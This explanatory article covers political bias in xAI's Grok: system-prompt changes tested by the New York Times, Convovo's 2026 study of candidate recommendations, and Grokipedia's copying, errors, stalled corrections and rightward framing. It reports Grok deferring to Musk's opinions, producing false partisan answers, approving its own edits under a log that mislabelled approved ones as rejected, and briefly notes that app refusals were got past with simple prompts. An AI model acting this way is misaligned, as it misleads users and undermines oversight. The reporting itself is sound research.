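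On 13 July xAI wrote that following Musk's opinions was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model. Two days later it added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok had been following Musk's opinions without anyone training it on them or telling it to consult them.

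### Changing only the prompt

The New York Times ran a test to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface that lets developers build the model into their own software, and repeated the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. This let them recreate older versions of the public bot without needing the older answers.

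The reporters also asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the question that had led to Musk's complaint in June. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that data "suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents". Although xAI had asked for "well substantiated" claims, the new prompt produced a false answer that agreed with Musk and was the opposite of what Grok had told the user on X in June.

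By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to more than half of the 41 questions to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData. Individual answers could change a lot. On 8 July Grok said that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it called this idea "subjective fluff" and said that there were two.

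If the Times's dates are right, the prompt of 11 July did not contain the "politically incorrect" line, and the instructions to be independent and to distrust the media would have been enough to keep Grok's answers to the right.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, though other tests put ChatGPT on the left. The comparison suggests that training had given Grok roughly the same political defaults as its competitors, and that the public bot leaned right mostly because of a few sentences in its prompt. If xAI had trained Grok heavily on one-sided "divisive facts", the unprompted version should have leaned right too. The reporters could have missed a mild effect, because they compared prompts rather than models from before and after the request.

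### Choosing candidates in 2026

Grok behaved very differently in a later test through the API. On 21 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, the research and design studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol about 479 races for Congress and state governor. For each race, Convovo asked "Who should I vote for", required the model to name one candidate, and added: "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) quotes this wording from the news site TechCrunch.

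Both models could search the web, and Convovo asked about each race three times. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) calculated the main totals from Convovo's published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. The smaller numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Chose the Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Other answers | 24 | 13 |
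| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

TechCrunch reported that Grok chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97 percent, but those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. As a share of all answers, Grok recommended a Republican 66 percent of the time and GPT a Democrat 75 percent. The models still differed widely, agreeing in fewer than a tenth of the races. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

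This is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's report that an earlier version, Grok 4.3, leaned left slightly more often than right in the Washington Post's June 2026 test. But the two tests measure different things. A model could give left- and right-leaning answers in similar numbers on separate issues and still favour one party when it has to choose a candidate.

Web search seems to have strongly influenced Grok's choices. Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT looked up healthcare and abortion. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of Grok's answers, and posts from X appeared in 41 percent. GPT's results came largely from Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal such as sexual harassment claims, so its choices were not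 purely partisan.

Convovo then turned search off and gave the models the candidates' names. In a sample of 30 races, GPT chose the Democrat 24 times and the Republican once. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three. Across the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", while for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines its choice.

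The evidence supports him on GPT, which kept its preference without search. Grok's refusals are harder to interpret, because they don't reveal which party it would have chosen. 林 also points out that Convovo removed search and added the names at the same time. And Grok writes its own search terms, so "the search pattern" doesn't explain why it looked up crime and immigration. Either training or instructions could have led it to do so.

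Grok may well have been given hidden instructions. Every request to it included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that Convovo had not written and could neither see nor remove. Parikh suspects that this text contains instructions, but nobody outside xAI knows what it says. If he is right, testers who use the API can't assume that they are seeing Grok without a prompt, and they could not simply repeat the Times' 2025 comparison.

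OpenAI objected that Convovo had used a developer interface and a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", whereas ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. This is a fair objection to treating the percentages as a description of everyday use, and it applies to Grok too, since both companies' consumer apps refused to answer Convovo's question. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an independent study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, supports OpenAI. For the study, 160 people in five states put election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, and only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. When ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

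Parikh replied that he had got past the refusals in both apps with simple prompts, and that the recommendations largely matched those from the API. He also thinks the lean could affect less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election. Grok's choice of sources, at least, looked quite different when the question was open-ended. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the election. Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote, and relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet.

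## The plan to rewrite human knowledge, and Grokipedia

On 21 June 2025, Musk also announced a plan to have Grok rewrite the corpus of human knowledge. Axios quoted him as adding, "Then retrain on that." Nobody outside xAI has seen such a corpus. The closest thing the company has released is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and that Musk promotes as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia.

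### From the June plan to an encyclopedia

At a conference in September 2025, Musk explained how Grok could do this kind of rewriting. According to Fortune (2025), Grok would identify what was true, partly true, false or missing in a page, such as a Wikipedia article, and then rewrite it. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, suggested publishing the results as "Grokipedia", and Musk announced the project soon afterwards. He called it "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe".

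This is very close to the June post, in which Grok was to add missing information and delete errors. No source explicitly says that Grokipedia is the June plan, but the inference is fairly safe because Musk was explaining how Grok takes in Wikipedia and other sources when Sacks made his suggestion. The rewriting seems to have been meant first for Grok and later for readers. Grokipedia is also far smaller than the plan. Even millions of articles are a small part of what a foundation model learns from, so Grokipedia doesn't resolve Marcus's doubt that anyone could automate the job for the whole internet.

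The method is also circular because it relies on Grok to identify false claims. Using Grok to sort the replies to Musk's request would have had the same problem.

There is no known evidence that xAI has trained any version of Grok on Grokipedia's text or on the replies to the request for "divisive facts". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) mentions training on Grokipedia only as something that might happen with future models. Such training would be easy, and a developer that gathers text from the open web could include Grokipedia by accident.

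Other companies' chatbots already use Grokipedia as a source. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million citations.

### A copy with changes

Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025. Musk had delayed the launch "to do more work to purge out the propaganda", according to Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out*. The next day it had 885,279 articles, compared with more than 7 million on the English Wikipedia. By August 2026, its home page gave a count of over 6 million.

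PolitiFact found that many of Grokipedia's first articles were copied almost whole from Wikipedia, which Wikipedia's licence allows if the copy credits the source. Musk said the copying was deliberate, and that his team had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". Some of the additions contained errors. The only line added to the article on the singer Feist said that her father had died in May 2021, but the source it cited was published in 2017, before that date.

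Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's two articles about himself a year after the launch. Adair (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that one article had merged him with a baseball manager of the same name who died in 2002. The other was about the right man, but in its 5,600 words he spotted 32 errors, including seven inventions, such as an award he never won. Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors, but Adair complained that it dwelt on trivial events, underplayed larger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He thought Grok was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet and could add balance where Wikipedia lacked it. In Adair's case, Grok did add missing information, as Musk had promised, but it also introduced errors that Wikipedia didn't have.

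### Correcting the encyclopedia

Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can highlight a passage and suggest a change. Grok approves or rejects it, and a public log records the decision. In the first few months, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. The analysis found that Grok had also begun to make most of the suggestions and was mainly approving its own changes.

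Quick decisions did not always lead to quick corrections. Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, found that her Grokipedia entry falsely accused her former team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that it took about two weeks to get the claim fixed.

In the summer of 2026, DiResta and her colleague Ronald Robertson noticed suggestions that had been waiting for more than six weeks. They wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a dull, well-documented update to the article on SpaceX, which had just gone public. That got no decision either. They then collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found that decisions had stopped around 24 April and that 13,002 suggestions were still "in review". Archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after that date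 showed no changes to the text.

Grok had been approving about three-quarters of the factual corrections until it stopped, so junk submissions don't explain the halt. DiResta and Robertson couldn't tell whether xAI was preparing a big revision or had given up on the project. Musk hadn't posted about Grokipedia since February.

They also found that outsiders can't rely on the log to tell which corrections Grok accepted. On 14 March 2026 xAI appears to have rewritten the encyclopedia in bulk, and many of the highlighted passages disappeared. The system then relabelled the suggestions attached to those passages as rejected, including ones that Grok had approved. Nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales were now marked as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article.

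Updates resumed in late September 2026, so the freeze lasted about five months.

### Sources and framing

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two encyclopedias' citations in *What did Elon change?* (2025). DiResta quotes Mantzarlis's figure that nearly 22 percent of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0 percent of Wikipedia's. The comparison favors Wikipedia because its own editors compile the blacklist and don't cite sites they have banned. But Triedman and Mantzarlis also used credibility ratings from earlier research, and some of Grokipedia's sources were very poor by that standard too. Grokipedia cited Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum, 42 times, though such sites made up a small share of its citations.

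*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examined Wikipedia's most heavily edited articles. Many of Grokipedia's versions stayed close to the originals, but a considerable number diverged, and these cited news media that leaned further right.

Early research on framing used small samples. *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl et al., 2026) used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to compare six pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on controversial topics. According to Vlahos and colleagues, the classifier placed most of the framing in both encyclopedias on the left, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Six pairs are too few to support strong conclusions about millions of articles. Another team compared the introductions of 395 pairs and found that Grokipedia's articles on US politics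 contained more praise and emphasized conflict less.

Vlahos and colleagues used a much larger sample. In March 2026 they collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world, and asked four AI models to rate each article from -2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Across the four models, 39 percent of the ratings of Grokipedia articles and 30 percent of the ratings of Wikipedia articles were not neutral. The table gives the share of articles that each model rated neutral.

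| Judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 70% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 90% |

The four models' estimates of how much bias there was varied widely, so the percentages mean little on their own. But all four estimates were higher for Grokipedia, including the one from Grok, which had written the articles.

The team then matched each politician to expert ratings of their party, and estimated the effect of each political trait with the others held constant. On Grokipedia, politicians whose parties were one standard deviation further right on economics got ratings 0.22 points more favourable. Those whose parties were more supportive of LGBT equality got ratings about 0.1 points less favourable. Politicians from parties with a stronger commitment to democratic norms also got more favourable ratings, which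 wouldn't be expected from right-wing bias alone.

No human checked the models' ratings. The prompt's definition of neutrality was based on Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, so the definition probably didn't decide the result.

### Stretching the political spectrum

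*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's articles on American politicians sentence by sentence. Its example is Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who in April 2019 signed a bill banning abortion once a heartbeat can be detected. Wikipedia's sentence gives the date, the bill's name and what it prohibits. Grokipedia's sentence gives the same facts, adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks, and opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate".

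They used a classifier called Political DEBATE to estimate the probability that the author of each sentence supports conservatives. It estimated 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's.

Koch and Posztos calculated a biography's "lean" by averaging this probability over its sentences and subtracting the average probability that the author supports liberals. DeWine's lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a shift of 0.126 to the right, which was also the average shift for Republicans. In February 2026, 89 percent of the 572 Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, as did 53 percent of the 590 Democratic ones. The average shift for Democrats was almost exactly zero. The results barely changed when the researchers repeated the test in November, after the March rewrite.

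On those numbers alone, Grokipedia seems to help one party and leave the other where it was. The picture changed when Koch and Posztos took account of how liberal or conservative each politician was. For 1,022 of them there is a score based on votes in Congress, which runs from about -1 for the most liberal to about +1 for the most conservative. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the biography sounds. But lean rises by 0.210 per unit of the score on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia, slightly more than twice as fast. In their results, the shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is roughly

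shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

This gives a shift of 0.20 to the right for a conservative with a score of +0.6, and 0.07 to the left for a liberal with a score of -0.6. At about -0.3 the two terms cancel out, so moderate Democrats move slightly right, strongly liberal ones move left, and the party's average hardly moves.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum without favouring a party. It does stretch the spectrum, but unevenly. In the example, the conservative's biography moves about three times as far as the liberal's, because the whole scale also shifts to the right.

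They also tested whether Grokipedia favoured candidates Musk had supported. His political fund, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 on the race of each of 27 Republicans in the sample in 2024 or 2026. Their biographies had shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the fund's money. The difference is well within the margin of error. With so few politicians, the test could have missed a small extra shift, but it rules out one larger than about half the shift for other Republicans.

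The classifier's biggest weakness is that it can't distinguish an author taking a side from one describing a politician's position. DeWine opposes abortion, so the phrase about him is accurate, although "pro-life" is the movement's own name for itself. A human reader might notice a slight tilt, but would hardly be more than 99.9999 percent sure of the author's politics. Grokipedia's articles are also usually longer, so they may say more about what politicians believe. But length can't fully explain the ratio, which was about the same in the third of pairs whose lengths were most similar.

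Koch and Posztos also do not know whether another company's model would have written the biographies differently. They suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If so, the stretching could be common to language models and unrelated to Musk's instructions.

### Musk's case against Wikipedia

Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and "an extension of legacy media propaganda". He argues that Wikipedia accepts established news organisations as valid sources and therefore inherits their slant. He had made the same complaint about Grok's answer on political violence.

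Some evidence supports him. Vlahos and colleagues cite a 2024 report by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to use more negative language about public figures on the right than about those on the left. Rozado called the tendency mild to moderate. Negative wording isn't always unfair, since an accurate article about a scandal will sound negative. But the four AI judges also rated Wikipedia's articles as slightly more favourable to politicians whose parties support LGBT equality and immigration, with effects of 0.08 and 0.04 points on the five-point scale.

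Wikipedia can also reduce its bias through revision. Koch and Posztos cite a 2018 comparison with Encyclopaedia Britannica by Greenstein and Zhu, in which Wikipedia articles with more revisions showed less bias. Grokipedia has no comparable group of editors. Thirteen people had made 42.6 percent of the human suggestions that DiResta and Robertson counted, and Grok decides what happens to each suggestion.

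If Wikipedia leans left, part of Grokipedia's move to the right could be a correction. Koch and Posztos can't rule this out because they compared Grokipedia only with Wikipedia. But correcting a general left-wing slant would move liberals' and conservatives' biographies in the same direction by about the same amount, so it wouldn't double the contrast between them.
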